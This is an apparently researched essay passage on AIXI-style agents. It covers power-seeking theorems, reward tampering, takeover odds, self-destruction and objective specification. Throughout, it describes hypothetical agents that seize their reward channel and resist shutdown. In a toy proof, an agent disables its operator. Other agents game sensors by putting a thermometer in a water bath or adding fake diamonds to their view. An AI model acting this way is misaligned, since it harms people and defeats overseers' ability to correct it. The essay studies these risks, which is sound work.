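The agent could also harm people by using resources they need. Cohen says in the University of Oxford account that the agent "can always use more energy" to fortify its sensors, even against something as unlikely as a comet. If it kept doing so, it would eventually leave too little energy for people to grow food. This would harm even people who had never heard of the agent and could not interrupt it. But the argument requires the agent to keep seeking more protection no matter how much it already has, which depends partly on its horizon.

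### How the incentive depends on the horizon

Suppose an agent has taken control of its reward and receives 1 at every step. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor $g$, and at each step there is a chance $h$ that it loses its reward permanently. The total value $V$ of its position is the present reward plus, if it survives, the discounted value of being in the same position one step later:

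$$V = 1 + g(1-h)V, \quad\text{so}\quad V=\frac{1}{1-g(1-h)}.$$

| Discount factor $g$ | Value at a risk of 0.001 | Value at a risk of 0.0001 | Value at no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.99999 | 990 | 9,091 | 100,000 |

At $g = 0.999$, cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the value from about 500 to 909. The agent would accept up to 298 steps without reward for this, even with the old risk continuing during those steps. At $g = 0.9$, removing the risk entirely adds 0.09, so the agent would not give up even one step's reward for it. For the original AIXI, which has a fixed last cycle instead of a discount factor, cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 with 1,000 cycles left raises the expected total reward from 632 to 952.

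Each successive reduction in risk adds less than the last. At $g = 0.999$, cutting the risk from 0.0001 to 0.00001 adds 81, and removing the remaining risk adds 10. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that could acquire more energy without losing any reward would keep doing so. It would stop if the reward it lost while collecting energy, or a new threat it provoked, outweighed the gain. Cohen's claim that the agent would always use more therefore assumes that it is strong enough to take resources with almost no loss of reward or added risk.

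### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Agents that don't tamper with their reward may also have an incentive to avoid interruption. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom later called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for a simple class of environments.

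These environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states. An action moves the agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, taken over many possible reward functions. In the notation used above,

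$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-g}{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

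The main theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function and reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or continue and settle in one of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to these three final states. Shutdown receives the 1 in two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward prefers to continue. With 1,000 final states besides shutdown, and all rewards different, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

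Turner and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting reward function, as long as the environment has the right symmetry. For an agent that maximises average reward, this means that the long-run outcomes available after one choice must include a copy of those available after the other. The choice between survival and shutdown usually meets this condition, because shutdown leads to one permanent outcome while survival leads to many. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. Another theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry that environments seldom have.

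The result is a count of reward functions, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. If a designer gave shutdown the highest reward, the optimal agent would go straight to it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, although they suspect it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also show that an action leading to more power can be the wrong choice for most goals. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

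The theorems also assume an optimal agent that sees the complete state of a finite world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They do not formally describe when a power-seeking agent would disempower anyone else, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which these theorems do not establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the thesis but doubts that it is much use for predicting how future agents will behave. It considers the thesis more useful for prediction if agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. It also objects that the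 earlier theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but this matters less here because AIXI maximises a sum of rewards by definition.

Once an AIXI has taken control of its reward channel, its objective is still the number arriving through that channel. If it expects that number to be zero after shutdown, the calculation in the previous section shows its incentive to avoid shutdown, without any need to count reward functions. The theorems are more relevant to whether a different objective would remove the incentive. They suggest that, in environments with the right symmetry, an objective chosen without regard to shutdown will probably still favour avoiding it.

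### Whether the agent could win

Even an agent with a strong incentive to take over may be unable to do so. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that once AIXI has settled on a proximal model of its reward, it would find and carry out a policy for taking over the world and setting its reward to the maximum, if such a policy exists. Whether one exists depends on the agent's surroundings and the actions it can take.

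Cohen and colleagues fill that gap with their fifth assumption, that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out. No known principle prevents a machine with internet access from gaining control of power stations and weapons, so a takeover is probably possible under this assumption.

But a plan can exist without the agent being able to find it. Turner and colleagues point out that for every lottery there is a policy that picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that this gives a player the power to win. Even with unlimited computation, AIXI has to learn from its percepts which ticket will win or which takeover plan will work. It may not learn enough before it has to act, and a failed attempt could lead its owners to destroy it.

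The sixth assumption, that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one, applies only where winning is possible. Even the best chess player cannot win with only a king left. In the later essay, Cohen defines "sufficiently advanced" as capable enough to take over the world if it tried. He admits that the assumption then amounts to the claim that an AI this dangerous is a coherent idea. This makes the assumption nearly true by definition and leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen does not expect an AI with only human-level ability to threaten humanity's survival, except by helping to create a more capable one, and he sets no limit on how long that might take.

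He estimates a 15 per cent chance that the fifth assumption fails for at least one in ten of the extremely advanced agents he has in mind, and a 5 per cent chance that the sixth fails for at least one in a hundred. These estimates are again meant to be optimistic. Overall, he estimates at least a 39 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe if somebody deploys an AGI by 2070. Of the 61 points he allows for survival, 48 come from the chance that governments or smaller groups prevent anyone from deploying dangerous agents, and only 10 come from the chance that at least one of his six assumptions fails for every such agent. So even on his figures, a catastrophe depends heavily on what people decide to build and run.

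### Whether cooperation would be cheaper

Attempting a takeover is also risky for the agent. Suppose its discount factor is 0.999 and it can earn a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work, with no threat of shutdown, for a discounted total of 600. A successful takeover would give it a secure reward of 1 per step, for a total of 1,000, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The agent will attempt the takeover only if the probability of success is above 0.6.

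The agent's owners could make peace more attractive by letting it keep the maximum reward. If the agent thought there was a 0.0001 chance at each step that they would change their minds, peace would be worth 909, and it would attack only if it was at least 91 per cent sure of winning. The agent might also need its owners for something, such as keeping its power supply running. But an agent that was nearly certain to win, and could replace everything people did for it, would still gain by attacking. Cooperation therefore protects people best when the agent is not much stronger than they are, but the sixth assumption is about an agent that is much stronger.

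*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) looks at games in which both sides can gain. Its main example is the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total payout grows each time one continues. A player who reasons backwards from the last move will stop at the first opportunity, because each player gains by stopping just before the other does. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at first and so earn more.

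Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a person in some games, is never outperformed in any, and never plays worse than an average human. In the centipede game, an AI that almost always stops at once does worse than an average human. If it continues more often, a person who can read its code can work out the best reply and finish ahead of it. Ismail concludes that no such AI can exist if people can read its code, respond perfectly, and remain unpredictable to it.

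He accepts that the result fails without access to the code. Even with access, the result would be hard to apply to AIXI, because nobody can compute what AIXI's equation will choose. A higher score in one game also doesn't give people control of the agent's off-switch. The centipede game shows that "beating" an opponent can mean different things when both sides can gain from cooperating, so the sixth assumption is clearest when the agent and its owners want incompatible things, such as control of the same switch.

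### Hutter's questions and the demand for a proof

In 2012, Hutter drew up a list of questions about an AIXI robot, including some about threats against its teacher. He expected the robot to improve itself, since that would help it collect reward, and to make copies or descendants if it believed they would serve its goals. He did not expect it to be able to tamper with its reward without dying, but if it could, its concern for long-run reward would give it a reason to protect itself afterwards.

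Hutter left open whether self-preservation would have to be innate, and suggested that an AIXI raised to believe in heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, would probably kill itself. Whether AIXI would try to survive would therefore depend on the reward it expects after death. Hutter thought many of the answers would depend on the robot's upbringing, and called the subject "essentially unexplored". But he hoped it might one day be possible to determine mathematically whether AIXI would be benign or would kill or enslave people.

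Nobody has yet proved what a physically built AIXI would do. The equation has a Cartesian boundary, which separates the agent from its environment, so no one in the environment can unplug it. A proof about a real machine would therefore need a different mathematical model. Cohen and colleagues describe their case as an argument from "a few assumptions", which is more cautious than Cohen's later statement that everyone's death follows from the six assumptions.

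Some sceptics say they would take the danger seriously if they saw a mathematical proof that AIXI would do evil. One reply is that such a proof would require a formal definition of evil, or at least of what people want, and that the lack of one is a large part of the problem. This reply only partly answers the sceptics, because a proof could use a single outcome that almost everyone would call harmful, without a complete account of human values. The proof would still have to describe that outcome, and the people in it, in terms that a program could check.

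Such a proof is easy to give for a toy world. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step from a channel it controls, and an operator has a 0.001 chance at each step of permanently cutting off the reward. The agent can permanently disable the operator, without fail, by spending one step without reward. With a discount factor of $g = 0.999$, disabling the operator is worth 999 and leaving the operator alone is worth about 500, so the optimal agent disables the operator. With $g = 0.9$, the values are 9 and about 9.91, so it leaves the operator alone. This proves that the agent with the longer horizon would harm the operator if it could. The toy world assumes that it can, but a proof about a real laboratory would have to establish that too.

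## What AIXI cannot represent, and whether that makes it harmless

The argument that AIXI would take control of its reward and fight off its owners assumes that AIXI can learn how the world works. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation is part of the world. How it values its own death depends on the scale of its rewards, and a badly chosen prior can stop it from ever correcting its mistaken beliefs. These defects would weaken the argument considerably if they would ruin a physical version of AIXI before it could threaten anyone.

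### The anvil problem

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is also running their mind. In AIXI's hypotheses, the agent's choices likewise always come from outside the environment.

AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, if one AIXI interacts with another, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true environment. Yudkowsky based his 2003 challenge on a similar gap in the bounded version, AIXI*tl*.

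Critics warn that a machine approximating AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, develops this objection as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reports the state of every transistor, so that the agent can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that the agent would still assume that its future actions will come from the same calculation, with its memories intact, because that assumption is built into AIXI's equation.

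An agent that mistakes a fatal experiment for a reversible one can accept far worse odds than it should. The agent that covered its camera with a piece of paper had 1,000 steps left and could return to work if the test failed, so the test was worthwhile at a 0.0015 chance of success. If failure would have destroyed the agent, the test would have needed a chance of about 0.6 to be worthwhile.

Xia also proposes punishing the agent a little more with each step it takes towards a danger. Bensinger answers that this teaches it only about dangers the programmers have thought of. The agent may also notice that the punishment comes whenever someone reaches for a button, and go back to the cliff edge when nobody is there to press it.

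Xia also suggests including programs that can halt, so that the agent can predict its own end. Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces the agent's whole experience and then halts will be longer than one that reproduces it and continues. He compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, which gives them little reason to expect that the next attempt will end the universe.

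A commenter on the essay disputed this comparison of program lengths, arguing that a program that simulates physics would have the anvil crush the computer like any other object, and would need extra code to keep producing percepts afterwards. Another commenter replied that every useful hypothesis already needs special code to pick out the agent's inputs from the rest of the simulated world. AIXI's prediction then depends on what that code returns after the computer is destroyed. If the code reads the voltage on a reward wire, a dead wire might mean zero reward forever, which would give AIXI a reason to avoid the anvil without any concept of itself. Nobody has calculated which of these programs is shortest.

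Experience could also help. The second commenter imagined a single AIXI agent running on linked machines in several places. When one machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act there, so it could learn what it would lose if the others were destroyed too.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a related problem about an agent that negotiates with someone who can read its code. An agent in that position might deliberately run a particular program to show that it will keep a bargain. An approximation of AIXI would not consider doing this, because it cannot represent the possibility that others can see its computation except through its actions. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur in practice.

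### Learning from interference

Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, according to a comment by Wyeth under Bensinger's essay. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand hold a pen, and so build a model of its body from the outside. Hutter has also pointed out to Wyeth that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. But people feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give a robot something like pain by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage, although this would protect it only from harm that the sensors detect in time.

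Wyeth's own solution starts from a gap in the definition of AIXI. The equation determines what AIXI does only after a history in which it chose every action itself. If somebody tampers with the hardware, so that the arm moves left when the calculated action was to move right, the equation doesn't define what AIXI does next.

In the obvious extension, the agent accepts the altered action as part of its history and plans from there. Wyeth compares this to taking back the controller after a friend has played badly. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes, and the agent likewise learns nothing about its hardware from the tampering.

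Wyeth's alternative recalculates what AIXI would have chosen at each earlier step. If the camera shows the arm moving left when the recalculated choice was to move it right, the agent needs a hypothesis in which something in the world altered its action. Wyeth proved that if the interference follows a computable rule, this version earns the same expected reward as an ordinary AIXI in an environment with that interference built in.

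He suggests that before engineers give the agent powerful limbs, they tamper slightly with its computer without damaging it. The agent could then learn which physical events spoil its actions, and infer that a falling anvil would spoil them permanently. It would avoid the anvil even though it could not believe that its choices depended on the computer.

The theorem covers an agent that computes its choices perfectly, which no real machine would do. A machine that gained computing power might judge its earlier choices to be poor and attribute them to interference. Wyeth thinks it might then conclude that more computing power reduces interference and try to acquire more, though he has not been able to prove this. If he is right, a change meant to stop the agent from destroying its own computer could give it a reason to seize computers that belong to other people.

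Other researchers have tried to include the agent in its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which predicts its actions and percepts as one sequence. In their simplest test, each percept copies the action before it. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of percepts shrinks towards zero.

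However, in that proof an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer could produce the sequence it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. They also show that joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, if its predictions are rescaled at each step to sum to 1. Whether this also works for random environments is an open problem.

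Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which Yudkowsky's institute developed. Its hypotheses also include machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", a theoretical device that answers questions about machines that use the oracle. This makes the agent no harder to compute than its environments, so it can consider a world that contains agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

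### Christiano's argument about despair

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argues that self-destruction is mild compared with AIXI's other possible failures. He imagines an approximation of AIXI running on a computer in an indestructible box, connected to the outside world. As the agent learns physics, it can explain its percepts in two ways. In one model, the laws of physics apply everywhere except at the computer, where the agent's choices enter from outside physics. In the other, the computer is an ordinary physical object, and physics alone determines its output.

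Both models predict the percepts perfectly, but *AIXI and Existential Despair* estimates that the second is about 10,000 bits shorter, because it doesn't have to specify where the agent's choices enter the world. That would make it $2^{10{,}000}$ times as probable under the universal prior. In the second model, the agent's choices affect nothing, so every action has the same expected reward. The agent would have to decide based on whatever unlikely hypotheses still made its choices matter, and Christiano expects its behaviour to become completely erratic.

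Wyeth replies that Hutter's construction gives each environment program the agent's actions as input. A program that uses this input doesn't have to generate the actions itself, so Wyeth thinks it will be simpler than one that derives them from physics. A comment on Christiano's post makes a similar point with a repeater that sends the agent's output straight back as input. An explanation that copies the agent's output is much shorter than one that produces the same complicated sequence without using it.

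This answer is convincing for the repeater, but less so for a program that already simulates the whole physical world. That program may need little extra code to get the computer's output, whereas the rival program has to specify where to insert the actions. But the physical model must predict the agent's choices exactly. No program that AIXI considers can do this for AIXI itself, and AIXI*tl* doesn't give its programs enough time to do it. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for an approximation whose decisions take little enough computation for one of its own hypotheses to reproduce them.

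Wyeth also argues that hypotheses in which the agent's choices have no effect don't change its decisions, because they add the same amount to the value of every action. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that its choices have no effect, the remaining 0.1 per cent determines what it does. If most of that 0.1 per cent describes ordinary physics with an agent in control, the agent will behave normally. But if the ordinary model is $2^{10{,}000}$ times less probable than its rival, strange hypotheses could easily outweigh it, as Christiano fears.

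### Death as missing probability

The universal prior already includes something like death. Some programs reproduce everything the agent has seen and then run forever without producing another percept, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If only two percepts are possible, and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, its estimated chance of death is 0.1. In general, after a history $h$ and an action $a$,

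$$L(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a),$$

where $\xi$ is AIXI's weighted mixture of environments and the sum covers every possible percept $e$. Death means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Designers don't have to specify that zero, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the expected total.

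Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on the numbers its designers choose for rewards. An agent that expects 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps values life at 600 and death at 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes life worth −400 and leaves death at 0, so the agent prefers to die. In the usual theory, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same total. Here, policies that lead to death lose less, because the subtraction stops when the agent dies.

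Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that already knows its environment. If all its rewards are negative and some action leads to certain, immediate death, it will take such an action. If its rewards are never negative, it will avoid certain death whenever another action has positive value. AIXI has to learn its environment, so it might be wrong about which actions would kill it.

The argument that AIXI would resist shutdown therefore assumes that it expects a positive reward for staying on. With rewards between −1 and 0, seizing the reward channel would at best give the agent 0 at every step, which is no better than death. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, so that an agent that became capable of destroying itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a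 relatively safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. It would have a reason to act against owners who kept it running, and if the quickest way to die was to blow up the building, it would have no reason to spare the people inside.

Death also distorts what AIXI learns, because the agent can observe its own survival but never its death. Suppose it starts out considering two environments equally likely. One has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step, and the other is safe but otherwise produces the same percepts. After surviving 20 steps, the agent believes the dangerous environment has a probability of about 11 per cent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero, even if the real danger never changes.

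An agent that had survived a constant risk of shutdown for long enough would therefore give up little reward to remove that risk. It could still expect actions it had never tried to cause shutdown. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and another leads off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that could lower its estimate of the danger.

### Priors that prevent learning

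AIXI can also avoid an action forever because of an unfounded expectation that it will be harmful. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior, called a "dogmatic prior", that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as AIXI expects the policy to earn more than some small amount of reward.

To construct it, they choose a policy $\pi$ and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent obeys $\pi$. After the first disobedient action, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then combine the two, for some small number $\varepsilon$:

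$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The prior is still universal, because every environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so its observations cannot change their relative weights.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the agent gives hell a probability of about 0.95. Suppose obeying $\pi$ earns 0.1 per step and deviating would really earn 1. The agent expects just under 0.05 per step from deviating, so it keeps obeying. It would learn from one deviation that hell doesn't exist, but it never deviates because it believes it would probably lose all its future reward. If a designer later cut the reward for obedience to 0.04, the agent might begin to disobey.

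Unlike a pure predictor, AIXI may never recover from a poor choice of prior, because it learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of reference machine. They construct a prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy by Legg and Hutter's measure.

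Their paper also weakens Hutter's claim that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. The same is true of every policy when the environments include all computable ones, because for each policy, some environments reward it and punish other policies.

Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which all actions look equally good to an agent with two possible actions and a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each program begins with $m$ bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse before the rest of the program receives them. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to the percepts it expects. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to identify a natural machine, so it is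 hard to say how likely a designer would be to choose a bad one by accident.

Wyeth thinks an agent is right not to explore when it considers exploration too risky. He suggests correcting its mistakes by giving it a record of other actions and their results. In the example above, a record of one disobedient action that earned a reward would immediately rule out hell. Leike and Hutter mention making AIXI explore more instead, which is risky in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

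### Whether a defective agent is a safe one

A commenter on Bensinger's essay argued that an AI has to be dangerous before it poses an existential threat, whereas "a suicidally foolish AIXI is only a waste of money". Bensinger partly agrees, because he doubts that an agent with AIXI's blind spot could improve itself enough to become a superintelligence, friendly or unfriendly. But in the same essay he writes that AIXI, given enough data, would work out that its best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it.

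These claims are compatible because AIXI's blind spot covers only its own computation. An agent could understand the camera, the reward wire and the people who press the button, and still be careless with the computer it runs on.

Whether the defects make an agent safer depends on the version of AIXI. The ideal AIXI performs the full, incomputable calculation. A direct approximation would run a computable version of the equation on a physical machine without changing its assumptions. In a repaired approximation, engineers would have corrected the defects that caused failures.

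| Defect | Ideal AIXI | Direct approximation | Repaired approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian boundary | It has no hardware to damage. | It may destroy its computer or fail to protect it. | It protects its computer, and may seek more computing power. |
| Death worth 0 | It avoids or seeks death depending on its rewards. | The same, if it can tell what would kill it. | It avoids death if its designers give it positive rewards to keep it working. |
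| Bad prior | It may follow a poor policy forever. | It may do the same, whether the policy is harmless or harmful. | It explores more, and may discover how to tamper with its reward. |

The defects protect people most when the agent is a direct approximation of AIXI. Suppose its operators have often paused and restarted it. Each pause would look to the agent like a sudden jump in the time on a clock, with no loss of reward. It might conclude that being switched off is harmless and leave its plug unguarded. But it would still lose reward if someone took the piece of paper off its camera, so it could attack people to prevent that.

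An agent that will eventually destroy itself could do a lot of damage first. Its blind spot might not matter until it did something unusual to its own hardware, and by then it could already control laboratory equipment or other machines. Erratic behaviour would make a long, coordinated takeover less likely, but it would not make a powerful machine safe for people nearby. A dogmatic prior would help only if the policy it enforced was harmless and kept earning reward.

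Developers would also have strong commercial reasons to repair the defects, since a robot that might drop an anvil on itself would be hard to sell. But the repairs tend to make the premises of the argument for danger true. Teaching the agent that damage to its computer reduces its reward gives it a reason to protect the computer from people too. Making it explore more increases the chance that it will test whether its reward comes from the camera. A careful designer might repair one defect and limit another, but would need a separate argument that the result was safe.

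Wyeth would take comfort in a proof that agents with AIXI's blind spot can't improve themselves, because it might show developers how to build useful systems without making them highly dangerous. He adds that the comfort would be limited, since increasingly powerful AI systems might automate building successors without the blind spot. Bensinger likewise expects that if AIXI built machines to act in the world, it would soon learn not to give them its own defect. Such an agent would be safe only if something prevented both its makers and the agent itself from building a version without the defect.

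## Replacing the reward with a better objective

AIXI takes control of its reward channel because it maximises only the number that arrives there. The natural fix is to give it an objective that describes what its owners want, but owners express their wishes in English, and AIXI's equation requires a mathematical function that assigns a number to every possible future. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the standard problem as an objective function that is "poorly or incompletely defined", so that the system's goals differ from those of its designers. Economists call a similar situation the principal-agent problem, in which the person given a task may not act in the interest of the person who delegated it.

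Suppose the owner of a greenhouse wants a machine to "keep it at 20 °C". A hired gardener would understand that she means the air around the plants, that a minute at 18 °C while the door is open does no harm, and that the plants should survive. A specification has to state all of this, along with how much worse 25 °C is than 19 °C, how much fuel is worth burning, and when the task ends. An ordinary thermostat works without these details because it can only switch a heater on and off. AIXI would search every plan its outputs allow, including plans that nobody had thought to forbid.

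Yudkowsky's objection to "just make suggestions" also applies to this phrase, because readers fill in the details by imagining a sensible person following it.

### Scoring the thermometer

The simplest change is to drop the reward and score the agent's observations directly. Let $x_t$ be the thermometer reading in hour $t$ and $g$ a discount factor below 1. The objective could then be

$$u=\sum_t g^t\,\big[\,19.5\le x_t\le 20.5\,\big],$$

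where the bracket equals 1 if the reading is in range and 0 if it isn't. The agent no longer has a reward wire to interfere with. It can, however, lower the thermometer into a small bath of water at 20 °C. If the heater can't keep up on cold nights and holds the air in range for 90 per cent of the time, while the bath holds the reading in range for 99.9 per cent, the agent will choose the bath and let the plants freeze.

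Yudkowsky explained to Karnofsky that the reward in Hutter's equation is one kind of sense data, and that a designer can easily replace it with any other function of the agent's inputs. AIXI would then maximise that function. But he said the equation gives the designer no way to make AIXI maximise a property of the outside world.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same failure in a small grid world. The agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can see only four squares at a time. It can step on a particular square to add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a small picture to its camera lens. The highest-scoring plan is to fill all four visible squares with fakes and walk to the goal area. An agent that needs its camera to navigate has some reason to keep the view clear,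 but that reason disappears if it can fool one sensor and navigate by another.

A function of observations can avoid the problem in principle. Everitt and colleagues point out that a score based on the whole history of actions and observations can reveal exactly which fixed policy the agent is following. A designer who knows a policy that reliably does the job can therefore reward only that policy. In the greenhouse, the machine would be rewarded for switching the heater exactly as a good thermostat would. But a designer who already has that policy could just install it. A more capable agent is useful because it might find a better way to heat the greenhouse, and the designer then has to score success without knowing the method in advance.

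### General utilities for AIXI

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI's objective by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. They are motivated partly by safety, since a designer may want to change the agent's goal without redesigning the rest of the agent. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity roughly means that the far future matters less and less, so a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.

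The condition excludes some objectives that sound reasonable. Suppose a crop is worth $1-1/t$ if the agent picks it on day $t$, and nothing if the agent never picks it. Picking on day 10 earns 0.9 and picking on day 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits ends up with nothing, so no policy is optimal. The thermometer score above is continuous because its discount factor makes distant hours count for less, so it has an optimal policy. In the example, that policy uses the water bath.

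A designer also has to decide how much utility to assign to a history that ends. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could also represent ignorance about what comes next. They consider a pessimistic agent, which responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst continuation under its utility function.

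The choice of method can reverse the agent's behaviour. In an example adapted from theirs to the greenhouse, running the boiler gently earns 1 point a day. Running it flat out earns 2, but each day there is an even chance that the history ends before the points arrive. The points for day $t$ count for $2^{-t}$ of their face value. Running the boiler gently forever is worth 1 in total. Running it flat out is worth 2/3 if a history that stops earns nothing more. Under the pessimistic rule, the agent instead assumes that the worst possible scores follow. The only possible daily scores are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is 1 point a day forever. Running flat out is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it despite the risk of an explosion. The two methods would agree if the lowest possible score were 0.

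Wyeth and Hutter allow a very wide range of goals, but they take the utility function as given. The function is still applied to the history of actions and percepts, so the designer has to find a way to work out the greenhouse's temperature from that history.

### Finding the temperature inside an unknown model

A designer could try to score the greenhouse itself by writing a utility function over AIXI's hypotheses about the world. Those hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which may not contain anything labelled "temperature".

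Three programs might all predict the same thermometer readings. One simulates every molecule, so the temperature is an average over molecular energies in a certain region. Another stores the air temperature as a single number and updates it with an equation for heating and cooling. A third uses a compact pattern in the readings and doesn't represent the air at all. A utility function that reads the seventh number in a program's memory might get the speed of one molecule from the first program, the temperature from the second, and nothing useful from the third. AIXI averages over infinitely many such programs, so nobody could label them one by one.

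A rule for finding the right quantity in a program would have to work on every program. "Find whatever best matches the thermometer" fails because the best match is the thermometer reading itself. "Find whatever causes the reading" could pick out the air in the greenhouse, the water in the bath or the voltage in the sensor. The ambiguity between distal and proximal models therefore affects the designer writing the objective as well as the agent.

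Yudkowsky proposed a much simpler test case. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. He asked for an agent with unlimited computing power that would try to make gliders without being told in advance that its world consists of cells. The agent would have to consider any kind of model and still maximise real gliders instead of its own inputs. In 2012, he called this an unsolved problem. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, raised the same difficulty about people, arguing that human values are hard to attach to AIXI's models because each model is one undivided program.

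To deal with the delusion box, Hibbard let the agent learn a model first and then defined the utility function on the model's contents. Everitt and colleagues describe this as scoring the agent's beliefs. A belief state summarizes everything the agent has seen that helps predict what it will see next. After the agent puts the thermometer in the bath, its belief state would record that the thermometer is under water and the air is cold, so a function that scores the believed air temperature would give the trick no points.

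The designer still has to read the belief state correctly. If the scoring function counts some unusual belief as "the greenhouse is warm", the agent has a reason to bring about whatever would produce that belief. The belief state may also omit the air temperature, because a model that learns only to predict observations need not track it if nothing the agent could ever observe depends on it. This is less of a problem if the agent can take the thermometer out of the bath and read it, because the air temperature then affects a possible future reading.

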